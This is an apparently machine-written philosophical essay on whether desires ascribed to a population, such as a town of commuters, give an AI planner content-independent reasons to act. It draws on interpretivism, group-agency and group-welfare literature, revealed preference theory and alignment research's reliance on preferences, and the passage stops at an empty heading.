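# Whether Values Ascribed to a Population Because They Predict Its Behaviour Have Normative Authority

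## What it means to ascribe a value to a population, and what authority would add

Newspapers report that the country wants change, traders say that the markets expect a rate cut, and platform companies claim that their users want shorter videos. Each of these statements attributes an attitude to a population. A population here is a large set of people, such as humanity or the users of a platform, who share no procedure for forming decisions. A nation counts as a population when one considers its people apart from the state that acts for them. Such statements are common partly because they help people predict behaviour. Someone who supposes that users want shorter videos, for example, will often forecast correctly what they will watch next. An ascribed value is a desire or value that an observer attributes to a population because the attribution predicts what the population does.

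Whether anyone has a reason to serve such a value is a separate question. It matters in practice because developers build many AI systems to infer what people want from records of what they do, and then to act on the inference. The relevant philosophy comes from two largely separate fields. Philosophers of mind have asked what it takes to have a desire, and moral, political and legal philosophers have asked when one party's will gives another a reason to act.

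### The intentional stance

These statements rely on a method of prediction that Daniel Dennett first described in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and calls the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he compares it with two other methods. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when foreseeing the effect of leaving a pot on the burner too long. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Nearly anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

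A predictor who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will pursue those desires in the light of those beliefs. If the thing is a person, the predictor at first ascribes basic desires (survival, food, comfort, freedom from pain) and a desire for whatever the person believes to be a good means to these. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and relaxes the assumption where the behaviour doesn't fit it.

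Dennett illustrates the power of the method with one side of a telephone call. An observer hears a woman say that her caller is coming home early, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up a bottle of wine. The observer predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who could calculate the motion of every particle might make the same prediction, but only by working through every junction and near-collision on the route.

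The "ought" in these steps is about which desires a predictor should attribute, and it does not imply that anybody else should satisfy them.

Interpretivism turns this method of prediction into an account of what it is to have a mind. For Dennett, a thing has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts much of its behaviour reliably, and its desires are those in the most predictive interpretation of it. Dennett considers the objection that anything would then qualify, even the lectern in his lecture room. If we credit the lectern with a desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He replies that this interpretation gives the audience no predictive power they did not already have, because everybody knew that the lectern would do nothing and could tailor the desire to fit.

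Another worry is that, on this account, beliefs and desires exist only in the mind of the observer. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers it with a test from the mathematics of randomness. A pattern is real, for Dennett, if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a grid of 900 dots in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, apart from some stray errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and then the exceptions takes far fewer, unless there are so many errors that listing them uses up the saving. Ascribing desires passes this test when it summarises a great deal of behaviour in a few words, even if it gets many particular cases wrong. But two observers can find different patterns in the same behaviour and predict it about equally well, which is a problem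 for anyone who hopes to serve the one desire behind it.

Some philosophers require more than a predictive pattern before they call an ascription true. Dennett reports that Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also shows up as a pattern of structures in the brain. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of an emerging interpretivist consensus that there are strictly speaking no beliefs or desires, although nobody can in practice do without the vocabulary. So even for a single person, the claim that an ascription predicts behaviour is separate from the claim that it is true, and connecting them requires a contested theory.

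### From persons to organised groups, and then to populations

The four steps don't require the thing to have one body. Dennett applies them to clams, chess computers and thermostats, and they extend easily to companies, courts and states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives two replies to the common view that talk of what a company wants is a useful but false metaphor. The first is that people seriously hold organisations responsible, as in the lawsuits against tobacco companies, which seems to presuppose that the organisations really intended something. The second is that the ascriptions explain and predict what organisations do, which is some evidence for their truth, though false theories can predict well too.

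An organisation's attitudes can also differ from those of its members. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, describe a company that hires a law firm to respond to legal trouble on its behalf. The lawyers take a position so technical that perhaps no one in the company understands it, but it is still the company's position. This is possible because the company has boards, officers and contracts that settle what counts as its decision, whereas a population has nothing comparable. Whether organised groups also have moral standing is a separate dispute.

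In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the political philosopher Christian List distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes. An *aggregate* attitude is a summary of what individual members think or want, under some rule such as majority or average. A *common* attitude is one that every member holds, while believing that every other member holds it, that every other member believes this of the rest, and so on. A *corporate* attitude belongs to a group that is itself an agent, with beliefs, desires and a capacity to act on them.

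Any population can have aggregate attitudes, even one whose members share nothing but a year of birth, and ascribing such attitudes commits us to little. An aggregate attitude depends on the rule that the observer picks, and List points out that the main user of the result is whoever makes the ascription. Aggregate attitudes can also be inconsistent. Suppose one of three people believes both that taxes are too high and that services are poor, a second believes only the claim about taxes, and the third only the claim about services. A majority believes each claim, but a majority also rejects their conjunction. This inconsistency would be a fault in one person, but nobody here is at fault because nobody holds all three majority views.

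List also distinguishes two ways of finding an aggregate attitude. A pollster can ask people for their attitudes and add up the answers, or an observer can infer the aggregate attitude from behaviour in a market. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, participants traded bets that paid one dollar if a given candidate won. Under simplifying assumptions about the traders, a price of 60 cents indicates a collective probability of 0.6 that the candidate will win. Values ascribed to a population are usually inferred from behaviour too, and List notes one hazard of this method, which is that people may trade on their beliefs about what other participants believe as well as on their beliefs about the election.

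A population can also have common attitudes. A banknote keeps its value because people commonly believe that it has value. But unanimity is hard to reach among a million people, and most statements of the form "the public wants X" describe wants that are far from unanimous.

List holds that only a sufficiently organised group can have corporate attitudes, so if he is right, a population cannot have them. He also places the burden of proof on whoever claims that a particular group is an agent. A stampede, for example, is better explained as a by-product of individual reactions than as the crowd's decision. An interpretivist could disagree with List, because Dennett requires only that behaviour be predictable through the intentional stance, whereas List requires organisation as well as behaviour that makes sense as the pursuit of goals. If an unorganised population behaved predictably enough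 as a single agent, it would seem to meet Dennett's criterion but not List's.

Even where the behaviour looks unified, though, the members may have no shared goal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of John Searle's in which people sitting on the grass run for the same shelter when it starts to rain, each intending only to get there. Actors in a play might make the same movements because together they intend to perform a scene. An observer who ascribed to the people on the grass a desire to gather under the shelter would predict their movements correctly, even though none of them wants to gather.

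### A town that drives to work

An invented example gives the problem numbers. A town has 1,000 commuters, each of whom goes to work by car or by bus and cares only about how long the journey takes. Let *n* be the number who drive. Cars slow down everybody on the road, including the buses, so that a car journey takes 25 + 0.025*n* minutes and a bus journey takes 35 + 0.025*n*. One commuter's options then look like this:

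| Other commuters who drive | Minutes if this commuter drives | Minutes if this commuter takes the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.025 | 35 |
| 500 | 37.525 | 47.5 |
| 999 | 50 | 59.975 |

Driving saves a commuter 9.975 minutes whatever the others do. So all 1,000 drive, and each journey takes 50 minutes. If they all took the bus, each journey would take 35 minutes.

Each driver saves less time by driving than they add to other people's journeys. One extra car adds 1.5 seconds to each of the other 999 journeys, or almost 25 minutes in total. The town's total travel time is 35,000 + 15*n* minutes, so every commuter who switches from bus to car adds 15 minutes to it. Game theorists call this kind of situation a many-person prisoner's dilemma.

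"The town wants to drive" predicts what happens perfectly. Every morning 1,000 cars set out, and they would still set out if the bus became five minutes faster. The ascription therefore also covers cases that nobody has yet observed, unlike the lectern's desire to stay put. Suppose an AI system plans the town's roads, using the record of past journeys as its guide to what the town wants. It can plan for the cars or plan so that everybody goes by bus. Does the town's want give the system any reason to plan for the cars?

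### Prediction, truth and reasons

Three questions about the ascription are easily confused: whether it predicts behaviour, whether it is true, and whether it gives anyone a reason to act. It plainly predicts the town's behaviour.

Whether "the town wants to drive" is true depends on which kind of attitude the speaker means. It is true if it aggregates what each commuter prefers to do given what the others are doing, since every commuter prefers to drive. But all of them would rather spend 35 minutes travelling than 50, so it is false as an aggregate of the outcomes they prefer for the town. The journey record alone does not distinguish these two readings. On List's account, the town has no corporate attitude of wanting to drive, because the commuters have no way of deciding anything together, though Dennett's criterion for ascribing such a want is less strict.

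A true ascription may still give nobody a reason to act. Dennett tells of an electrician who explained how to protect an underground water pump from lightning. The electrician said that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, so the remedy was to offer it a better and more obvious path than the one through the pump. This relied on the ascribed desire and, in a manner of speaking, satisfied it, but the only reasons for doing so concerned the pump and its owner. A road planner can likewise use "the town wants to drive" to predict where queues will form without having any reason to satisfy that want.

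Lightning is an easy case, because few people think it really wants anything. But even when a system meets a serious standard of agency, the fact that it wants X does not by itself give others a reason to bring X about. List describes his own definition of an agent as purely positive, and says that it leaves open how agency in this thin sense bears on a system's normative status.

### Normative authority

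One candidate for the missing connection is normative authority. An attitude or decision has normative authority if it gives others a reason to act on it because of whose it is or how it came about, and not only because its content is good. Philosophers of law have examined this idea closely, since they want to know whether anyone should do what the law requires *because* it is the law. In *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, Edmund Flanigan calls such reasons "content-independent", a term he takes from H. L. A. Hart. A content-independent reason to do what someone decided or wanted would still have applied if, within limits, they had decided or wanted something else.

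Suppose a woman asks her children to bury her. Her request gives them a reason to do so, and they would have had a reason to cremate her if she had asked for that instead. But if she had asked them to burn down the house, her request would have given them no reason to do it. Flanigan recommends asking whether the law gives people reasons at all before asking whether it obliges them, and the same order suits the town. For the town's want to have authority, it need only be a reason in itself for the AI system to act accordingly, even if other considerations outweigh it.

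Evidence can resemble authority, because in both cases a different attitude would have supported a different action. A visitor who follows the crowd out of an unfamiliar station would have gone the other way if the crowd had. But her reason for following is that the crowd probably knows where the exit is, and she loses that reason once she sees the exit herself. A reason based on authority doesn't disappear in this way, so the children still have a reason to bury their mother even when they know for certain that cremation would be cheaper and would upset nobody.

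The moral importance of individual people also differs from authority. A moral patient is a being that others can benefit or wrong for its own sake. A baby is a moral patient, and its pain gives others a reason to relieve it even though the baby has made no decision or request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* describes a similar contrast in law between a legal right, which is an interest that warrants placing others under an obligation to protect it, and a legal power, which is an ability to create or change obligations. Moral importance resembles a legal right, while authority resembles a legal power because whoever has it can change what others have reason to do by deciding one way or the other.

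In the town, the journey record is good evidence that driving saves each commuter about ten minutes, but poor evidence that anyone prefers a town full of cars. Because the commuters matter, the AI system has a reason to save them time, and planning for buses would save each of them 15 minutes compared with planning for cars. Suppose the system knows all this. If it still has a reason to plan for cars because the town wants to drive, that reason must come from the standing of the want, or of the people and choices behind it.

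### Six answers

A thoroughgoing interpretivist can hold that the town's desire counts just as a person's does, because in both cases having a desire is just being predictable in the right way. An economist may set aside the town's desire and serve whatever preferences the 1,000 separate choices reveal. If the commuters treat driving as the accepted way to behave, and criticise those who don't drive, one can argue that the practice itself binds a planner. Others hold that a want has authority only when the people who have it approve of being guided by it, which cannot be established by counting cars. A democratic theorist will say that authority comes from a legitimate procedure, such as a fair vote on the road plan, that gives even the losers a reason to accept the result. The most deflationary answer is that "the town wants to drive" is evidence about what would benefit the commuters or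 what they would choose together, and has no authority of its own.

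## The case that a population's desires count as a person's do

Someone who thinks that the commuting town really does want to drive can argue from there to a reason for serving that want. The argument has four premises:

1. What makes a state a desire is the part it plays in a system, or the use that observers can make of it in predicting what the system does.
2. Some groups have states that are desires by this test.
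3. Satisfying a subject's desires benefits that subject.
4. If an action would benefit a subject, others have a reason to do it.

Together these imply that others have a reason to satisfy the desires of some groups. If the town is one of those groups, the AI system that plans its roads has a reason to plan for cars, even though everybody would get to work sooner if they all took the bus.

The first premise combines two theories of mind, functionalism and interpretivism. Functionalists look at what happens inside a system. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, describes a functionalist agent as one whose internal mechanisms keep its attitudes coherent, so that it tends to want the means to its ends and to avoid believing contradictions. In a company, these mechanisms are committees, commands and consultation. For interpretivists, the right outward behaviour is enough. A bank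 meets both standards. But nothing in the town reconciles one commuter's plans with another's, so the premise can apply to the town only in its interpretivist form.

The third premise moves from a fact about behaviour to a fact about what is good for someone. Warren Quinn and Chris Heathwood have objected that even a single person's merely behavioural desires have no bearing on what is good for that person. Defenders of group well-being have mostly faced a different challenge, which is to show that a group is the kind of thing that can benefit.

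### How a group could be better or worse off

In *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, Takahashi (2026) argues that organisations such as firms, charities and states can be better or worse off in their own right. He starts from the simple desire-satisfaction theory, on which a subject's well-being rises when what it wants comes about and falls when it does not. He also assumes that the true theory of well-being for people is true for every subject. So if the desire-satisfaction theory is right about people, any organisation that has desires also has well-being.

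He gives two reasons for thinking that some organisations have desires. First, organisations have aims that seem to belong to them and not only to the people who work there. Firms aim to maximise their profits, and a charity may plan to fight poverty by investing in agriculture. It is hard to see how something could have goals and projects without having desires, or something close enough to count. Second, functionalism allows a thing to have desires even if it is built quite differently from a person.

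Takahashi concludes that organisations can also have well-being on most rival theories. Some desire theorists count only the desires a subject would have under idealised conditions, and an organisation could have those too. Others hold that certain things are good for a subject whether or not it wants them, and many of their lists include achievement, which organisations can clearly attain. Even some hedonists think of pleasure as the attitude of being pleased about something, which need not involve any sensation. Only theories that tie well-being to felt experience exclude organisations.

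What is good for an organisation can also differ from what is good for its people. Suppose a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. Every employee and shareholder gains, but the company loses assets, and Takahashi thinks we might accurately call the decision bad for the company.

The town's want to drive can add to the case for cars only if the town has a good that is at least partly independent of the commuters' good. In *What Is Group Well-Being?*, Wiland (2022) distinguishes four views of how a group's well-being relates to that of its members. On a reductive view, it is a mathematical function of theirs, such as the total or the average. On an independent view, it depends on something else, such as a firm's profits, and on a partial view it depends on both. Eliminativists hold that groups have no well-being at all. If the reductive view is right, the town's want adds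 nothing, because any function that rises when every member gains will be higher with the buses.

Wiland thinks the independent view might be right about profit-making corporations. He is more doubtful about looser groups, such as people waiting for a Walmart to open. Each of them could be better or worse off, but he does not think the crowd could be. He finds eliminativism plausible for groups that seem to be "merely populations".

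### The consciousness requirement

Many philosophers hold that a thing has well-being only if it can be phenomenally conscious, meaning that there can be something it is like to be that thing. This is the consciousness requirement in Takahashi's title. A few philosophers believe that some groups are conscious, but Takahashi grants for the sake of argument that none are, and disputes the requirement instead.

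Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, support the requirement by appealing to theories of well-being. They point out that it follows from hedonism, since pleasures and pains are felt, and think it may follow from more attractive theories too. Perhaps friendships, knowledge and projects improve a person's life only when the person endorses having them, and endorsing them means feeling positively towards them. Takahashi replies that most theorists reject the view that only conscious experience affects well-being, and that Lovett and Riedener give no argument for their account of endorsement. In his view, the theories that most philosophers discuss count against the requirement, because they imply that organisations do have well-being.

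Takahashi adds that an organisation could have a level of well-being even if well-being depended only on felt pleasure and pain. He imagines Daisy, who lost the capacity for pleasure, pain and desire after a car accident but can still speak and understand other people. Her well-being can no longer rise above zero or fall below it. Yet she is worse off than she was before the accident, and that comparison makes sense only if she has some level of well-being now. He concludes that her level is zero and that an organisation's might be too.

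Daisy is conscious, so the example undermines an argument for the requirement but does not refute the requirement itself. It also offers little support for satisfying a group's desires. If a subject's well-being is always zero, satisfying its desires cannot make it better off. Takahashi suggests that we might still have obligations not to lie to such a subject or break promises to it, but such obligations are not reasons to give it whatever it wants.

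The requirement also explains why chairs, apples and bottles of milk have no well-being. Takahashi thinks that a weaker condition explains this equally well: a thing has well-being only if it has the capacity for consciousness *or has a part that has well-being*. This rules out chairs, which have no such parts, but not organisations, which have people as parts. Some may object that the "or" is arbitrary, but he answers that in both cases the capacity for consciousness lies within the thing. He compares this to an apple, which is red because many of its outer parts are red.

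Takahashi's counterexample to the original requirement is Ian, who loses the capacity for consciousness in a car accident at the age of five. Ian recovers after 30 years, has another accident five years later, spends 30 more years in a vegetative state and then recovers for the last five years of his life. His life was surely unfortunate for him, so as a whole it has some level of well-being. But it is doubtful whether Ian, considered as someone who lasts for 75 years, has the capacity for consciousness, since he lacks it for 60 of those years. Takahashi infers that a whole can have well-being because some of its parts do. He then extends the point from parts in time to parts in space, so that groups can have well-being because their members do.

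A defender of the requirement could apply it moment by moment and say that a life as a whole has well-being if the person has it at some moments. Takahashi asks why well-being at some times should be enough for a whole life to have it, if well-being in some members is not enough for a whole group to have it. A natural answer is that it is Ian who is conscious in each of his conscious periods, whereas Takahashi assumes that the group is never conscious.

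The step from time to space is the weaker part of the case. Takahashi accepts that the analogy is not a robust argument on its own, and relies on the logical point that adding an alternative to a true necessary condition cannot make the condition false. This is correct, but it establishes only that a group's lack of consciousness need not rule out its having well-being. The positive case still depends on the group having desires, achievements or something similar of its own.

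### From organised groups to populations

Takahashi confines his argument to groups with some internal structure and a formal or informal way of making decisions, and he stays neutral about other groups. *The Good Life & Group Agents* (2025), a dissertation in defence of group well-being, is also about groups that are agents. The restriction matters because much of Takahashi's evidence that groups have desires comes from how they are organised. A firm's desires depend on what happens in its decision procedure, so they can differ from its members' desires, but the town has no such procedure.

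Takahashi's weakened requirement does not exclude the town, since the commuters have well-being, but it excludes very little. He concedes in a footnote that if any collection of things makes up a further thing, the requirement may let in too many entities and would then need some restriction on which parts and wholes count.

An interpretivist about populations needs a way to determine which groups count as subjects. The town's 1,000 commuters include more than 10³⁰⁰ possible groups, and "this group wants to drive" perfectly predicts the behaviour of each one. If predictive success were enough for a desire, and having a desire were enough for well-being, each group would be a further subject that the planner could benefit by choosing cars. Organisation is the obvious criterion, because it gives a group a boundary that does not depend on who is describing it, but the commuters are not organised.

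Interpretivists who write about groups have added further conditions. In her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), Deborah Tollefsen builds on Dennett and Donald Davidson to argue that organisations are genuine agents. But she holds that an agent must have a rational point of view, one from which it deliberates and which is "a locus of authority and responsibility", not just a perspective from which its actions make sense. Her later book argues similarly. Ritchie (2016), reviewing it in *Groups as Agents*, explains that the rational point of view lets an agent assess whether its attitudes are consistent and true, and that the book concentrates on structured groups with decision-making processes, such as corporations and governments.

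Suppose the town is a rational agent that wants short journeys and knows how long each option takes. We would predict that it goes by bus, but every morning it drives. To predict the driving, we have to say that the town wants to drive for the sake of driving, which none of the commuters wants. Even with that desire ascribed, our prediction would fail if the bus became ten minutes faster, because every commuter would then save time by switching to it. The commuters' separate desires explain both the driving and the switch, without any deliberation by the town.

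Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, argues that interpretivists should not infer a collective's desires from its outward behaviour alone. On this internalist version of interpretivism, the main evidence for what a collective wants is what its members believe and want as they take part in its internal processes. Corver writes about organised collectives, and the commuters take part in no such processes. But if we did look at what the individual commuters want, we would find only that they want to get to work quickly.

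Philip Pettit, List's co-author on group agency, also requires organisation. His *The Conversable Responsible Corporation* contrasts corporate bodies, which are agents in a straightforward sense, with unincorporated groups. His *Five elements of group agency* (2025) adds that the members of a group agent must acquiesce in the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, through which the group can make commitments and keep them. The town's commuters don't meet this condition, because nobody can make commitments on their behalf.

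A population might still have a good of its own without having any desires. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* defends this possibility for species, which have no decision procedures. On this view, a species' well-being is what benefits its members, considered as part of the species and taken together. This can include their social organisation insofar as it supports their welfare. A similar account of the town would favour whatever supports the commuters' lives together, which points towards the buses regardless of what an observer predicts the town will do.

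### Agents without moral claims

Even if the town passed every test for agency, it might not be a moral patient. Collins describes a standard picture on which groups can be agents, and can even deserve blame, but have no moral rights that rest on their own importance. Functionalism and interpretivism allow for group agency because they do not treat feeling as essential to it, but philosophers who hold the standard picture think moral claims depend on feeling. Collins quotes Kendy Hess, who argues that if people could not experience hunger, humiliation or hatred, it would not really matter whether others respected their property or heard their voices. List and Pettit similarly work on the assumption that groups lack whatever makes individual people distinctively valuable, such as the right kind of sentience, and they endorse the principle that something is good only if it is good for individual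 sentient beings. If they are right, a company can really want something even though only people benefit when it gets it.

One could reply, with Kant, that moral rights come from autonomy. Collins notes that organised groups seem autonomous in the relevant sense, but that philosophers have tended to take this as a reason to reject the Kantian view. A population that cannot make decisions would have a weak claim to autonomy in any case.

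Collins accepts for the sake of argument that fundamental rights require sentience, and argues that groups acquire sentience from their members. She begins with the claim that complex machines satisfy the functionalist and interpretivist tests but do not deserve blame, because they cannot feel remorse. If groups can deserve blame, they must have something that present-day machines lack. She proposes that a member can feel remorse on the group's behalf. The feeling must fall within the member's role, arise because of that role, and occur while the member is performing it and adopting the group's point of view.

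Collins applies the same conditions to other emotions. If a university drops in the international rankings, a lecturer who privately does not care about rankings may still feel humiliated while doing her job, because the university's informal norms require it. The attitudes that make this feeling humiliation come from the university, so Collins attributes the whole emotion to the university. The university may then have a right not to be gratuitously humiliated. Collins thinks such rights are few. A lecturer's hunger is not the university's hunger, since her role does not specify how often she should eat, and Collins doubts that group emotions could justify a right to vote.

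An obvious objection is that only the lecturer feels anything here. Collins agrees that there is a single feeling and that it occurs in the lecturer, but she holds that it is bad for the lecturer only insofar as the lecturer is operating as part of the university. That is hard to believe, because spending a day feeling humiliated is bad for the lecturer herself, wherever the attitudes behind the feeling came from.

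The account would not cover the town even if it succeeded for universities, because the roles and the point of view exist only within a structured group. A commuter in a traffic jam may be frustrated, but the town has not given her the role of driver, and she does not see the jam from the town's point of view. A football supporter who feels humiliated when the national team loses comes closer to fitting the account, because Collins allows informal expectations to shape a role. But a nation considered apart from its state has no structure in which supporting the team could be a role. And a right against humiliation would not give anyone a general reason to satisfy a group's desires.

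### Members' interests in acting together

Lovett and Riedener deny that organisations have any moral status, and try to explain why organisations seem to have some. Someone who breaks a promise to the University of Oxford seems to wrong the university, and a successful lawyer who grew up in an orphanage seems to owe the orphanage gratitude. But Goldman Sachs has no right to vote, and breaking up Standard Oil was nothing like killing a person.

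This mixture is awkward for anyone who derives moral claims from an organisation's desires. If frustrating those desires wrongs the organisation, a Goldman Sachs that wanted the vote would seem to have a complaint about being denied it. If organisations have no welfare, denying the bank the vote does not harm it, but neither does breaking a promise to it. Takahashi is inclined to give groups only partial moral status, but leaves the question for separate discussion. A defender of the four premises could also say that the bank's desire is a reason to give it the vote, though one that other people's interests easily outweigh.

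Lovett and Riedener propose that the claims belong to the members. People have an interest in doing things well together, and in particular in taking part in successful group agency, which can achieve things that no individual could, such as caring for thousands of orphans over a century. Breaking a promise to an organisation makes it harder for the organisation to act successfully, and this sets back its members' interest in taking part. The explanation still works after all the original staff have left, because the current staff have the same interest. But people benefit from taking part only if they do so willingly, so an enslaved cook gains nothing of this kind from helping to run a restaurant.

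They also consider anime (Japanese animation) fans, an informal group. They find it plausible that a fan could owe the fandom something like gratitude, but they doubt that the fandom is an agent. They say that if it is one, it is closer to a hummingbird than to a human being, so obligations concerning it are lighter. It also lacks the sophistication to accept a promise. The commuters have even less of a shared project than the fans, who may at least meet to celebrate a film. Each commuter who drives is just getting to work. If their interest in acting together gives the planner any reason, it is a reason to help them coordinate, which would probably mean planning for buses.

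### Being benefited and having authority

Suppose, though, that all four premises are true and apply to the town. The town would then be one more beneficiary alongside 1,000 people. Planning for cars makes the commuters lose a total of 250 hours every morning, so the planner should choose cars only if satisfying the town's want is worth more than those hours. None of the premises gives any reason to think it is.

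The town's want would also lack authority. The planner's reason to satisfy it depends entirely on the town's good, so the planner could set the want aside whenever doing so would satisfy more of the town's desires overall. The desire-satisfaction theory makes this easy to miss because the reason changes with what the town wants, as a content-independent reason does. If the town had wanted buses, satisfying that desire would have benefited it instead.

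A dog's desire to eat a bar of chocolate may count for something, and an owner who takes the chocolate away might offer a biscuit instead, but nobody thinks the dog gets to decide what it eats. An adult does get to decide whether to have an operation. If she refuses, the surgeon may not operate anyway on the grounds that she would satisfy more of her desires by living longer, even if that is true. Others can benefit both the dog and the patient, and the dog's desire is probably easier to predict.

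## The case for serving what people's choices reveal

The surgeon must accept the patient's refusal because the decision belongs to the patient. People make smaller decisions like this when they buy bread, pick a train or open an app, and a value ascribed to a population might get its authority from those decisions. On this view, "the town wants to drive" is shorthand for what 1,000 people choose. Nobody has to show that the town itself has desires or can benefit, because a planner who serves the ascribed value is serving the commuters.

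### From purchases to preferences

Economists have had a theory of how choices show preferences since 1938. Paul Samuelson set out that year to explain what consumers buy without relying on utility, understood as a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe. He started from purchases, prices and incomes. Suppose a shopper has £10, a loaf costs £1 and a piece of cheese costs £2. She buys four loaves and three pieces of cheese, although six loaves and two pieces of cheese would also have cost £10. Economists say she has revealed a preference for the basket she bought over the other one.

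The theory requires her to be consistent. Suppose that the following week a loaf and a piece of cheese each cost £2 and she has £16, so she can again afford either basket. If she now buys the six loaves and two pieces of cheese, no fixed ranking of the baskets would explain both purchases. Later economists proved that a shopper who avoids such contradictions, including those that only appear across a chain of several baskets, buys as if she were maximising some utility function. Economists could therefore use utility again as a summary of choices, much as Dennett treats a desire as a summary of a pattern in behaviour.

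Real people are less consistent than this, so AI researchers usually allow for error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) describes the most common method, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes choice *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × E[*U*(*c*)]), where E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of *c* and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If *β* is zero, the person chooses at random. If *β* is 1 and two options differ in expected utility by 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 raises this to 88%. To infer preferences, a researcher looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most likely under this formula.

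### Reasons to defer to choices

One argument for relying on choices is that people usually have to give something up to make them, which they don't have to do when they merely state a preference. A passenger who tells a pollster that she values her time can exaggerate without losing anything. If she pays £5 more for a train that arrives half an hour earlier, she shows that the half-hour is worth at least £5 to her. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* notes that economists tend to work with preferences because they can measure revealed preferences.

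Even if purchases are better evidence than polls of what people prefer, a planner still needs a reason to give people what their purchases reveal. One reason is that people usually know what is good for them. Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes a version of this claim on which preferences reliably indicate a person's good if, among other things, the person is a good judge of it. But then a choice matters only as evidence of what is good for the person, and a planner with better information about that could ignore the choice.

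The argument from paternalism comes closer to establishing authority. An official who overrides people's choices whenever something else would be better for them treats them as an owner treats a dog that is about to eat chocolate. If the official defers to them instead, a passenger who picks the slow, cheap train gets it, and she would have got the fast one had she picked that. Her choice therefore gives others a content-independent reason to act on it.

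That reason applies only narrowly, though. A customer who orders soup has a claim to a bowl of soup, but she hasn't authorised the waiter to bring her soup every day or to serve it to the next table. An AI system that acts on inferred preferences often oversteps in both ways. It supplies things people haven't chosen but probably would, and it settles matters that affect everybody. Each commuter who drives has decided only how she will travel, but the road plan determines how long everyone's journey takes.

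Defenders of revealed preference can also point out that the main alternatives require someone to judge what counts as a person's real preference. If a planner serves what people would want after more reflection, someone has to decide what information they should have and when they have reflected enough. A record of choices already exists, and nobody has to correct it. Whether this advantage holds in practice depends on how researchers infer people's values from the record.

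### Inferring a society's values step by step

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, propose a method for doing this. They doubt that a single average can represent a society, so their method looks for several groups with different priorities. It works as follows:

1. The researchers name the values. For train travel they chose time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.
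2. For each value, a neural network learns to score the options. It trains on comparisons of which of two options serves that value better.
3. Each group has a weight for each value, and the weights add up to 1. An option's overall score for the group is *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + *w*₃*A*₃, where each *A* is the option's score on one value and each *w* is the group's weight for it. The Boltzmann formula, with *β* set to 1, turns the scores of two options into the probability that a member prefers one to the other.
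4. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best fit that person's choices, adjusts the model to fit each group's members better, and repeats. Now and then it adds or removes a group at random, in case it has settled on a poor solution.
5. The researchers compare the results for different numbers of groups. They want the groups to fit their members' choices well and to differ clearly from one another.

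They tested the method on a survey in which 388 Swiss train travellers each made nine choices between two routes. With a single group, the model matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices and put nearly all the weight on comfort. With three groups, it matched 84.5%. About 262 travellers were in a group that cared mostly about comfort, 88 in one that put time first and 38 in one that put cost first. People on business trips were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the cost group. The algorithm had no data on the purpose of anyone's trip, so this is some evidence that the groups reflect real differences.

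But the researchers' own decisions also shaped these results. They picked the three values and defined each one. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter wait between trains, and where a route was better on only one of these, they left the comparison to the network. This happened in 28% of cases, which they suspect helps explain why comfort did so well in the single-group model. They also chose three groups, although two scored slightly better on their own index, because the third improved the fit more noticeably.

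For comparison, the researchers trained a model to predict the choices without reference to values, and it matched 96% of them. Its scores agreed with their comparisons of time, cost and comfort at about the rate expected by chance, or below it. If an ascription got its authority from predicting choices, a railway should follow this model, even though it attributes no recognisable value to anyone.

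The travellers were also answering a survey, so they could choose the more expensive route without paying for it. The argument that people give something up when they choose therefore does not apply to them.

### Preferences in alignment research

The same shortcut from preferences to values is common in research on AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started from four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. They found that 82% of the 94 used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles. Of the same 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not specify which group's values they meant.

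These figures probably overstate how dominant preferences are in the field as a whole. All four starting papers are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to share that interest. Some of the judgements were also difficult, and the readers agreed on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles in 85.5% of cases and on whether it defined value at all in only 75%.

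In many of these papers, "preferences" are far removed from everyday choices. Typically, a language model produces two answers to a prompt, and a paid rater, or sometimes another language model, marks the better one. Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 paper in which OpenAI acknowledged that its method aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". Overruling a rater may be unwise, but it is not paternalistic, because she is not deciding anything about her own life when she prefers one answer to another.

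### An exchange about eating meat

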